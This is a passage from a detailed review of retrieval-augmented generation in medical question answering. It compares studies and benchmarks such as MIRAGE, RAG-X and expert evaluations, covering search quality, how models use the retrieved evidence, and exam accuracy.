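Zheng and colleagues also tested whether MIRIAD helps a model recognise hallucinations it did not write itself. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score rose from 45.9 to 68.5, but its accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 66.6%. If half the test answers were hallucinated and F1 measures how well the model detected them, the share it caught rose from about 31% to 73%, while the share of correct answers it wrongly flagged rose from 4% to 39%. Much of the F1 gain may therefore come from the model calling answers false more often.

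When GPT-3.5 rewrites the source text, it can introduce errors that then enter the store as if they came from a journal. The prompt also barred references to specific studies, so a finding about one group of patients can turn into a general statement. Five medical experts reviewed a sample, but they all agreed on whether a pair was factual for only 7 of the 15 pairs that all of them saw (46.7%). Of the source text, 98.4% dates from 1970 to 2021, so the collection cannot supply recent guidelines.

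### Choosing sources instead of adding them

When open literature brings in too much irrelevant or outdated material, a developer may do better with a smaller set of trusted sources. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this in neurology in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. They put 130 questions to three versions of the search engine Perplexity, first with the open web and then with only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Each system answered every question four times, and two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

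| Perplexity version | Correct answers, open web | Correct answers, two trusted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, a commercial system for clinicians that searches biomedical literature, scored 82.5%. All the Perplexity versions improved when they had less to search, and the two stronger ones then outscored OpenEvidence.

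The experiment is fairly clean because the researchers changed only the permitted sites. But they had written the questions from the academy's guidelines, so the trusted sites were almost certain to contain the answers. A patient whose condition the academy does not cover might get a worse answer under the same restriction. The safety gains were also less impressive. The share of answers rated "wrong", the category that included potentially harmful ones, fell by about a third for Sonar but hardly changed for the two stronger versions. Those two improved mostly by correcting answers that had been partly right.

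Ranking by quality and date is less drastic, since it keeps every source but favours the better ones. Palem, Chen and Yue (2026), in *ET-RAG*, score each passage as

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.3 × quality of evidence + 0.2 × recency

where the quality score depends on the type of study. Take an invented case in which all three quantities run from 0 to 1. A new case report has a similarity of 0.8, a quality of 0.2 and a recency of 1, and scores 0.66. An older meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has values of 0.7, 1 and 0.5, and scores 0.75. It ranks first although its text matches the question less closely.

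That is usually sensible, but a case report may be the only evidence of a rare side effect. The date term also does not solve the problem of superseded guidelines. If two editions have similar wording and the same quality score, the new one will rank higher, but both may still reach the model.

On 40 questions about Alzheimer's disease, the system averaged 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for a system that ranked passages by similarity alone. The test is too small to support firm conclusions. It had only ten questions of each type, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.80 on single-choice questions is one question. The researchers wrote all 40 questions from ten papers, a model graded the answers, and the comparison does not separate the effects of quality and date.

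### How few studies isolate PubMed Central

A matched test of PubMed Central would add its full-text articles to the store and change nothing else. Published studies rarely do this. Xiong et al. and Nourbakhsh et al. compared several collections, but their PubMed text consisted of abstracts. Newer systems often use abstracts too. For example, *BioHarness* (2026) searches about 20 million of them.

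*Biomedical Question Answering via Multi-Level Summarization on a Local Knowledge Graph* (2025) includes full-text articles but combines them with abstracts, textbooks, StatPearls and a simplified Wikipedia, so any of these could be responsible for a better answer. Lin, and Müller and colleagues, compared full text with abstracts directly, but they measured search performance, not answers. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman compared the finished text, but it was about genes and used papers from several services.

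The effect may also be small. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that most differences between expert and lay collections were small. If PubMed Central raised accuracy from 70% to 72%, a test that gave each system different questions would need about 8,000 questions per system for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

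## Whether the system finds relevant passages and uses them

Adding papers to the document collection helps only if the retriever finds the right passage and the model uses it. The most detailed medical study of these two steps found large losses at both.

### On the topic or useful for the answer

A retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, which is a poor guide to whether they help answer it. For example, a pain relief trial may rank high for a question about the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen without stating that dose.

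In diagnosis, the most useful passage may not resemble the question. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the US medical licensing exam. A man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy, and the question asks how the drug that caused it works against the cancer. The drug is cisplatin, which cross-links DNA, but the question doesn't name it. A search using the question's text found nothing that identified the drug, and GPT-3.5 replied that it could not determine the answer.

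For this reason, Kim and colleagues required a relevant passage to support at least one must-have statement, not just to be on topic.

### From the search results to the answer

In this Yale-led evaluation, 18 medical experts made 80,482 annotations on 200 questions and 800 answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question twice, once with retrieved passages and once without. Nine medical students compared every passage with every must-have statement, which alone took 30,784 judgements (16 passages × 1,924 statements). They also traced the references in each answer back to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers. The same person graded all four answers to a question without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

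Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or about 3.5 per question, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages in their top 16. Together, the 16 passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements.

The search found evidence for about four in ten must-have statements, and the models cited only some of it. The passages that GPT-4o cited supported 30.6% of the statements, and those that Llama cited supported 22.1%. The search therefore missed more evidence than the models left uncited. Both models also cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Citations are an imperfect sign of use, though, since a model can use a passage without citing it or cite one that it ignored.

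In this study, the share of answers in which every statement was factual fell by up to 6.0 percentage points with retrieval, and the completeness of the answers fell by up to 5.3 points. Failing to retrieve evidence need not make an answer worse, because the model may have learned the missing fact in training.

Kim and colleagues linked false statements and omissions to different failures. Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were less likely to be factual. Irrelevant passages can do harm, as in Llama's answer about poison ivy, which included material on the comic-book character. Omissions were more common when the search had missed the evidence or the model had not cited it.

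The evidence on omissions is stronger than the evidence on false statements, because the researchers could compare the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. They could not do this for false statements, and hard questions may produce both poor search results and more errors. Raters also agreed only moderately on factuality, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.512.

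Even with real documents in the prompt, the models cited some works whose existence the researchers could not confirm. Llama did so substantially more often than GPT-4o.

### Correct answers without the evidence

A system can also answer correctly after its search has failed, so accuracy alone does not show whether retrieval worked. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) checks whether the retrieved passages contained the reference answer to each question and whether a model judge rated the system's answer as faithful to the passages. The paper tests this approach on 59 questions about US preventive care guidelines, using Llama-3.1-8B and three passages per question.

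| | Judge rated the answer faithful | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages contained the answer** | "Effective use": 49.2% | "Information blindness": 8.5% |
| **Passages did not contain it** | "Lucky guess": 33.9% | "Correct rejection": about 8% |

The system answered 71% of the questions correctly, although the passages contained the answer to only 57.6%. The model must have answered some of the others from memory or from partial evidence.

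"Lucky guess" is a misleading name, because the categories do not depend on whether the answer was right. The judge rated 83.1% of the answers faithful, but only 71% were correct, so some faithful answers must have been wrong. The 33.9% may also be too high, because the program that checked whether a passage contained the answer compared wording and sentence similarity, and could have missed an answer phrased differently.

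The judge's faithfulness score is more worrying because it averaged 0.84 out of 1 even though the passages apparently lacked the answer to four in ten questions. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the system was well grounded in its sources.

Retrieval still helped on these questions. Llama answered 35% of them correctly with no passages and 54% with the whole guideline in the prompt. But the questions came from guidelines in the document store, which favours retrieval.

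Giving a model the right documents directly is another way to separate poor search from poor reasoning. Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, asked two small Gemini models whether the literature supported each of 100 biomedical claims, contradicted it, or held too little information to tell. The searches ran on live PubMed.

| What the model had | Claims for which the search found the right paper | Accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Accuracy, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
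|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 55% | 59% |
| One search with the claim's own words | 6% | 53% | 49% |
| Up to four searches that the model wrote | 19–20% | 62% | 62% |
| The right abstracts | – | 86% | 79% |

The differences between the first three rows are not statistically significant, but the models did significantly better with the right abstracts than with their own searches. For these models, the main obstacle was finding the evidence. The gap probably overstates this problem slightly, because PubMed may hold other papers that settle the same claim. On claims with a clear verdict, the models were still correct 75% of the time when their own searches missed the right paper.

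The single search made the models answer "not enough information" more often without making them more accurate. They gave that answer for 59% and 70% of the claims, but it was the correct answer for only 36%.

Searching made the models' citations much more relevant. Without search, 327 of the 335 PubMed identifiers they cited were real, but a judge model from another family found only three of those papers relevant to the claim. When the models wrote their own searches, about two thirds of the cited papers were relevant.

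### Better queries and fewer passages

Kim and colleagues then tested two established methods, one aimed at the poor search results and the other at the irrelevant passages. The first, query reformulation, changes the text that the system searches with:

1. The model answers the question without retrieval, reasoning step by step.
2. The system removes the reference list from this draft and uses the rest as the search query instead of the question.
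3. The retriever ranks the passages by their match to the draft.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the passages.

In the chemotherapy question, a draft that named cisplatin would lead the retriever to passages about cisplatin.

The second method, evidence filtering, removes passages before the model reads them. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs to classify whether a passage contains supporting evidence. The filter checks the top 256 passages and keeps the highest-ranked ones it accepts, up to a set limit. If it rejects them all, the model answers without any passages, which reduces the harm from a failed search.

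The filter often disagreed with the experts' labels, scoring an F1 of 0.62 against them, but it did better than the same model without the training (0.52) and GPT-4o (0.44).

Filtering and reformulation both improved accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answered 53.9% of questions correctly without retrieval, averaged across five sets of multiple-choice questions. Ordinary retrieval added 2.1 points, filtering alone 3.9, reformulation alone 4.8, and the two together 6.6. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, reformulation alone added 2.4 points and the combination 2.6, so filtering added little to reformulation.

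The main risk of reformulation is that the search repeats the model's first mistake. In one case about a sick child, the model's draft favoured parvovirus B19 infection, so the system searched for evidence on parvovirus and found nothing on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

*HYPER* (2026) tries to avoid this by writing three queries. One looks for evidence that supports the provisional answer, one for criteria that separate it from its rivals, and one for evidence on the notable features of the case. In its example, the question is which disease causes severe anaemia at birth. The provisional answer was wrong, but the queries about rival diseases and notable features found evidence on when the diseases begin, which led the model to the right answer.

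### Nine models on new questions

Kim and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with enhanced retrieval, their term for combining reformulation and filtering. They used 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks that had not been used to develop the methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without retrieval and the change in percentage points with each kind of retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Enhanced retrieval |
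|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. Enhanced retrieval did better than ordinary retrieval every time, but the two strongest models did best without retrieval. MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, behaved much like general models of similar accuracy.

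Some of these differences could be due to chance. They were not statistically significant for GPT-4o with either kind of retrieval, or for Llama-3.1-70B with ordinary retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B's gain with ordinary retrieval was only just significant (P = 0.046), with no correction for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.4's loss of 2.6 points with ordinary retrieval was significant, but its loss of 1.0 point with enhanced retrieval was not.

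The researchers also used 1,278 clinical cases published in the JAMA family of journals, each with four possible answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with ordinary retrieval but was 84.4% with enhanced retrieval. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.2 points, but none of these drops was significant. Enhanced retrieval raised accuracy by 5.0 points for the smaller Llama, 3.5 for the larger one and 2.0 for GPT-4o.

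The choice of documents mattered too. Of the stores tested with enhanced retrieval, only the full one, which mixes PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines, helped both Llama models on every type of question. On the JAMA cases, searching only Wikipedia reduced accuracy, and so did searching only the textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines. A developer therefore cannot assume that a smaller, purely medical store will do better than the full one.

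Retrieval looked more useful on real hospital records. The two Llama models read 2,019 dermatology consultation notes from the Yale New Haven Health System, with the doctors' assessments removed, and listed possible diagnoses. The smaller model's first diagnosis was correct in about 44% of cases without retrieval, 52% with ordinary retrieval and 55% with enhanced retrieval. Ordinary retrieval did not significantly improve the larger model's accuracy, but enhanced retrieval raised it from about 59% to 64%. The hospital's data rules required the records to stay on its own computers, so the researchers could not test GPT-4o or GPT-5.4. The records also cover only one specialty in one health system.

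#### What the experts found

Accuracy improved, but the evidence was still unreliable. Experts checked 27 of the JAMA cases that Llama-3.1-8B answered. Enhanced retrieval raised the share of relevant passages in the top eight from 41.7% to 53.7%, but it found no relevant passages in six cases, compared with five for ordinary retrieval. Even with the filter, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant.

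In a slightly larger set of 45 cases, 88.8% of the model's statements were factual without retrieval, 87.4% with ordinary retrieval and 91.1% with enhanced retrieval. The difference between the two kinds of retrieval was not significant.

Two dermatology residents then reviewed the smaller Llama's diagnoses for 40 hospital cases without knowing which method had produced them. The top three included at least one appropriate diagnosis in 72.5% of cases without retrieval, 75.0% with ordinary retrieval and 85.0% with enhanced retrieval. Again, the difference between the two kinds of retrieval was not significant.

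The model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases under every approach, which gives no sign of a safety benefit. But 40 cases are too few to detect even a halving of that rate, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed.

### Why stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical document collections contain and what public benchmarks test. If so, retrieved passages add little, and irrelevant ones can still mislead the model. The information a strong model lacks is also likely to be more specialised, and so perhaps harder to find.

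Retrieval has little room to improve a strong model's accuracy. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 got only 14.6% of the JAMA cases wrong. Ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy by a net 5.0 points. If it corrected a fifth of the original errors, it also made about 9% of the previously right answers wrong.

Strong models might also have seen the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores without retrieval. The researchers checked for this, and excluding the few suspect questions barely changed the results. Such checks can miss questions that a model was trained on only in paraphrase, but memorisation does not seem to be the main explanation.

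The researchers believe these results do not make retrieval unnecessary for strong models. The best reasons to use it in medicine are new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records, which models cannot have learned in training and benchmarks rarely include. This is a reasonable objection to drawing broad conclusions from exam questions, but it is not evidence that retrieval would help with these documents.

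#### Evidence newer than the model

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) comes closer to testing new evidence. It has 65 questions about treatments, based on 50 systematic reviews that Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models worked as agents, choosing their own searches of PubMed and a similar database. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it matched the review's conclusions, certainty and findings on harm.

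When the agents could find the review, their average scores were between 0.84 and 0.90. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases where the agent had read the review and in 29.8% of cases where it had never retrieved it. Part of that gap may be because hard-to-find reviews concern harder questions. In a second test, Gumus hid the reviews for 40 of the questions and let the agents see only papers published before each review's search. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57.

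These agents could therefore report a recent review well but struggled to reach its conclusions from the earlier literature. This suggests that adding reviews to a document collection may help more than adding the trials they summarize. However, the benchmark did not test the models without search, and physicians have not yet finished checking the scoring criteria.

#### Patients' records

*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) compared letting models search a patient's raw record with giving them a prepared selection of evidence. Searching improved the results by 5.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.0 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.7 for GLM-5.2, but only Claude's gain was significant. Because the models had information from the record in both conditions, the comparison shows the value of letting them choose the evidence rather than the value of the record itself.

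### Searching more than once

Kim and colleagues tested only systems that search once per question. Repeated searching could help when the model has to learn one thing before it knows what to look for next, as in the chemotherapy question. The method of Xiong and colleagues has the model write follow-up queries, answer each one from retrieved passages, and use those answers to write the next. GPT-3.5 took four rounds to solve the chemotherapy question:

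1. It asked how the chemotherapy drug for this cancer works, and found nothing useful.
2. It asked about the side effects of such drugs.
3. It asked which of them can cause hearing loss, and found cisplatin.
4. It asked how cisplatin works, and found that it cross-links DNA.

On the licensing exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7% without retrieval, 66.5% with one search and 73.6% with follow-up queries. On a set of simpler medical questions, follow-up queries scored only 0.4 points higher than a single search. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of queries.

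*MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a second model to check whether the retrieved passages support an answer. If they don't, this model describes what is missing, and the system searches again with that description added to the query, for up to three rounds. Without the repeated searches, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model and the question set.

Repeated searching also gives the model more rounds of reasoning, which can account for much of the improvement. *From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from that of the retrieved passages. In its system, the model writes eight answers to a question. If the answers disagree, the model searches for evidence on the points of conflict, ranks its earlier answers by quality, and tries again with the new passages and the ranked answers in the prompt.

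Combining repeated answer revision with searches and ranking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 55.4% to 62.2%, averaged over seven question sets. Revision without any search added 3.3 points, the searches added 1.9, and the ranking added 1.6, so retrieval accounted for just over a quarter of the gain. The proportion was similar for the larger Qwen3-32B, where the searches added 1.8 of 5.5 points.

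Searching more often did not help by itself. Two earlier methods that also search repeatedly scored 56.1% and 56.9% with Qwen3-8B, about the same as a single search (56.8%). On the hardest question set, Wu and colleagues' system took 71 seconds per question, compared with 6 seconds for the model alone, and wrote about 25 times as much text.

Models also do not always use all the searches they are allowed. In Saqlain's test, they could search four times but averaged 1.4 and 1.7 searches per claim. Current tests may not require much searching. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) notes that leading models can answer many medical questions from memory and that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark for long medical searches.

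### Deciding whether to search

Searching for every question takes time and, for a strong model, sometimes lowers accuracy. An alternative is to search only when the model is unsure of its answer. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 questions. It measured confidence as the gap between the model's probabilities for its two most likely options. The last column of the table gives the AUC of this measure for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

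| Question set | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy when always retrieving | How well confidence predicted correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Confidence was a good guide on the two easier sets, where retrieval made little difference, but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where retrieval added 11.2 points. Other measures of confidence, including the model's rating of its own certainty, did no better there. Self-rated certainty also worked poorly on specialist questions for five much larger models, scoring between 0.41 and 0.61.

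She and colleagues recommend retrieving by default unless someone has checked the model's confidence on the kind of question it will face. That makes sense for a model that gets only 15% of the questions right, but it is doubtful advice for stronger models, given GPT-5.4's losses with ordinary retrieval. She and colleagues did not test whether retrieval helped their five larger models. Their store was also unusual, since it held 10,000 documents from the training set of an exam benchmark. Even a reliable sign that an answer is probably wrong does not show whether the store contains anything that would correct it.

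Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, use a model's internal representations to decide when to search for evidence. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they found that its internal representation changes more erratically from layer to layer when a reasoning step contains a factual error. They trained a small classifier to detect these erratic changes. When it flags a step, the system searches for evidence and the model rewrites that step. Across four question sets, this was as accurate as searching after every step and needed 72% fewer searches.

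With this method, Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 25 points on one question set, far more than retrieval usually adds. But the main store searched in these tests held factual statements that GPT-5.1 had written for each question set. The results show that the classifier is good at deciding when to search, but a store of ordinary medical papers would probably produce a much smaller gain.

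## Whether retrieval raises the share of correct answers

Most tests of medical retrieval use exam-style questions and report the share answered correctly. The effect of retrieval on a model's overall score ranges from a gain of more than 30 percentage points to a loss of seven. Much of that spread seems to come from the choice of questions and how well the model did without retrieval.

### What an exam score shows about hallucination

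A model that picks a wrong option on an exam question has in effect made a false claim about medicine. If retrieval makes that happen less often, the model will probably also make fewer false claims when it writes about the same topics. But exam accuracy is only a rough guide to this, because an exam question lists the possible answers. The model can't choose a drug that doesn't exist, and it usually can't answer that it doesn't know, although that is sometimes the safest thing to tell a patient.

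Lucky guesses also count as correct. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Then

accuracy = q + (1 − q)/4

Under this assumption, a model with 70% accuracy answers only 60% of the questions correctly without guessing, and a three-point gain in accuracy means a four-point gain in that share.

Exam questions are also tidier than patients' questions. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of ways to adapt language models to clinical decisions and noted that exam questions give complete information and a limited choice of answers. They therefore don't fully test how a model handles uncertainty or details that emerge later. Researchers also may not check the explanations that models give for their choices. Xiong and colleagues had every model reason in writing before it chose an option, but scored only the choice.

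### MIRAGE and its two kinds of question

Xiong and colleagues published MIRAGE, the first large benchmark for medical retrieval, in 2024 together with the MedRAG toolkit. Its 7,663 questions come from five existing sets. Three sets contain 6,545 questions from medical exams, and the other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain 1,118 questions about research findings. The researchers tested 41 combinations of document collection, retriever and model. They used only the question as the search query, since a patient would not supply a list of possible answers.

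Retrieval raised the average score of each of the six models by between 1% and 18% in relative terms. The smallest gain was PMC-LLaMA's, from 52.4% to 52.9%, and the largest was GPT-3.5's, from 60.7% to 71.6%. The effect differed sharply between the two kinds of question. The table shows the change in percentage points with the combined store, averaged over the sets of each kind.

| Model | Three exam sets | Two research sets |
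|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −2.2 | +19.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | +23.7 |
| Mixtral | −0.7 | +21.2 |
| Llama 2 | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| MEDITRON | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA | +0.1 | +1.2 |

GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, did worse with retrieval on all three exam sets. Its largest drop, from 69.9% to 66.7%, was on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. But on PubMedQA, retrieval raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%.

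The benchmark's average gives each set equal weight, so the research questions make up 40% of the score but only 15% of the questions. GPT-4 gained 6.5 points on that average with retrieval. With every question weighted equally, its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 74.6%.

The research questions gained so much because PubMed contains their answers. Xiong and colleagues removed the source abstract of each PubMedQA question from the prompt but left it in the document store, and their search ranked it first for 79.6% of the questions. A single passage was enough for high accuracy on this set, and adding more passages lowered accuracy. Without the abstract, a model has to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" about a finding it may never have seen, and even GPT-4 scored only six points above random guessing.

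#### Comparing the collections

The choice of collection mattered most on these research questions. GPT-3.5 answered 74.3% of the BioASQ questions correctly without retrieval. When it was given passages from textbooks or StatPearls, its accuracy fell to about 60% with any of the better search methods. Those collections did not contain the answers, and the passages apparently misled the model.

Xiong and colleagues found that PubMed was the only single collection that improved results on all five question sets, but this holds only if one picks the best search method for each set. Each of the six methods they tried with PubMed lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on at least one exam set. The combined collection, which added textbooks, StatPearls and Wikipedia to PubMed, improved results on all five sets with four of the six methods, so it was the safer choice for this model.

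On the exam questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of retrieved passages, up to 32. With eight or fewer passages, it could be less accurate than without retrieval.

### A pooled estimate

A 2025 meta-analysis combined studies that compared systems using retrieval with baseline language models on clinical tasks. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

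An odds ratio compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the estimate applied directly to accuracy, a model's accuracy would rise from 60% (odds of 1.5) to 66.9% (odds of 2.03), or from 90% to 92.4%. But the analysis pooled the systems' total impact on clinical tasks, which is broader than the share of correct exam answers, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

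A single number also probably cannot describe such different systems. Patel and colleagues did not pool their 35 studies because the models, tasks and measures varied too much. They judged 25 to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. The odds ratio is decent evidence that published systems tend to beat their baselines, but weak evidence of how a new collection would affect a particular model.

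### Five open models and four stores

In June 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether the gains from MIRAGE would carry over to models that a hospital could run itself. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion. Each model answered questions from ten sets, half from lay people and half aimed at experts. Three of the expert sets were multiple-choice exams, and the other seven sets asked for written answers.

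They compared four retrievers: BM25, MedCPT, a fusion of the two, and TF-IDF, an older method of keyword search. Each retriever searched four stores separately:

- 16.2 million PubMed abstracts;
- about 126,000 passages from medical textbooks;
- 1.24 million questions and answers from Yahoo Answers, a general website where anybody could reply;
- about 112,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on the website HealthCareMagic.

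The model always received the top five results. The table gives its accuracy on the three exam sets, averaged over the retrievers.

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
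| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |

Retrieval lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The three small models lost between 1.9 and 7.1 points. Llama-3.1-70B had the only gains, 0.5 points with PubMed and 0.1 points with Yahoo Answers.

The choice of document store made surprisingly little difference. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 80.1% with PubMed and 80.6% with Yahoo Answers. Most passages from either store probably did not answer the question but still influenced the models' answers, since accuracy was lower than the 82.8% the models averaged without retrieval.

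Retrieval hardly changed scores on written answers. The largest average gain in ROUGE-L was 1.18 points out of 100, for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed. About 70% of that gain came from the 80 BioASQ questions, whose answers come from PubMed. Llama-3.1-70B gained 0.44 points on average with PubMed, but would have lost points without the BioASQ questions. Results in MIRAGE also split this way between questions with answers from PubMed and the rest.

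#### Where the text and the tables disagree

On the exams, Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with textbooks. Nourbakhsh and colleagues understate these losses when they write that the two large models stayed within one or two points of their baseline, though that description fits the written answers.

They also write that the choice of retriever changed results by no more than two points for any model and store. But with PubMed, Llama-3.1-70B scored 86.5% using MedCPT, 85.6% using BM25 and 82.1% using the two combined, a gap of 4.4 points between the highest and lowest scores. In discussing written answers, they say Mistral-7B lagged behind the other small models, although it had the highest ROUGE-L of the three. The introduction illustrates the typical gain with a 1.16-point rise in Llama-3.1-8B's BERTScore, but that figure comes from the BioASQ questions alone.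 Across all seven sets, the rise was 0.38 points.

On US medical licensing exam questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.1% without retrieval, 91.7% with Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with the textbooks that students use to prepare for that exam. The content of the passages seems unlikely to explain this pattern, which casts doubt on the scoring. Perhaps some prompts led the model to phrase its answer in a way that the scoring program could not read.

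A separate test with worked examples had a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9% of exam questions correctly with one example in the prompt, but only 10.1% with ten. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving a readable choice. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the prompt. Retrieved passages also lengthen the prompt, so part of the small models' losses may be due to prompt length rather than medical content.

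### When every passage is relevant

To find out whether poor search was to blame, Nourbakhsh and colleagues picked 100 PubMedQA questions for which a model judge had rated the text from all four retrievers as sufficient to answer the question. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. The table shows the share of correct answers with BM25.

| Model | No retrieval | Relevant passages | The same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
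|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Relevant passages greatly improved the accuracy of the Llama models but did not improve that of the Qwen models. With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Llama-3.1-70B's gain of 25 points is therefore real, while the small changes for Mistral and Qwen could be chance.

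The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence. That seems right for Qwen2.5-72B, which did no better when it was given the answer. But Llama-3.1-70B improved a lot when the search succeeded, which suggests that search was a large part of its problem. Newer models may also use evidence better. In Saqlain's test of biomedical claims, both small Gemini models improved by at least 20 points when they received the right abstracts.

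The judge's rating of "enough information" was also rough. On the same questions and with the same rating, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.66 with BM25's passages and 0.54 with MedCPT's, so some passages must have been easier to use than others.

With the unrelated documents added, every model did worse than it had without retrieval, whichever retriever it used. The 20 unrelated documents were added to five others, so they made up four fifths of what the model received, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe them as a small amount of distracting text. That proportion is close to the one in Kim and colleagues' expert evaluation, where 78% of the retrieved passages were irrelevant. The comparison is imperfect because a real search returns near-misses rather than random documents, and a model might find near-misses easier to learn from or harder to ignore.

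Length alone probably does not explain the drop. When the researchers varied the number of ordinary search results on a sample of exam questions, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B did best with 25 or more. Both did badly when 20 of 25 documents were unrelated. Mistral-7B's accuracy, however, fell steadily after three passages, to 51%.

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier and a simple pipeline that doesn't re-rank passages or search a second time. The researchers judged written answers by their similarity to a reference answer, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether an answer was based on the retrieved passages.

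### Two more favourable tests

Two studies published earlier in 2026 reported results in favour of retrieval. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) built a benchmark of 14,816 test items in English and Chinese. Its 13 sets include multiple-choice questions, questions with written answers, and tasks such as extracting drug interactions from a text. The model received eight passages from a collection that combined Wikipedia and PubMed, wrote a first answer, reviewed it, and then revised it.

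On the same five English question sets as MIRAGE, retrieval raised GPT-4o's average from 80.2% to 85.2% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 53.1% to 63.9%. Most of the gain again came from PubMedQA, where GPT-4o improved by 21 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 38. Six of the eight models did slightly worse with retrieval on the general medical questions, but GPT-4o improved from 86.5% to 89.3% on the US licensing exam.

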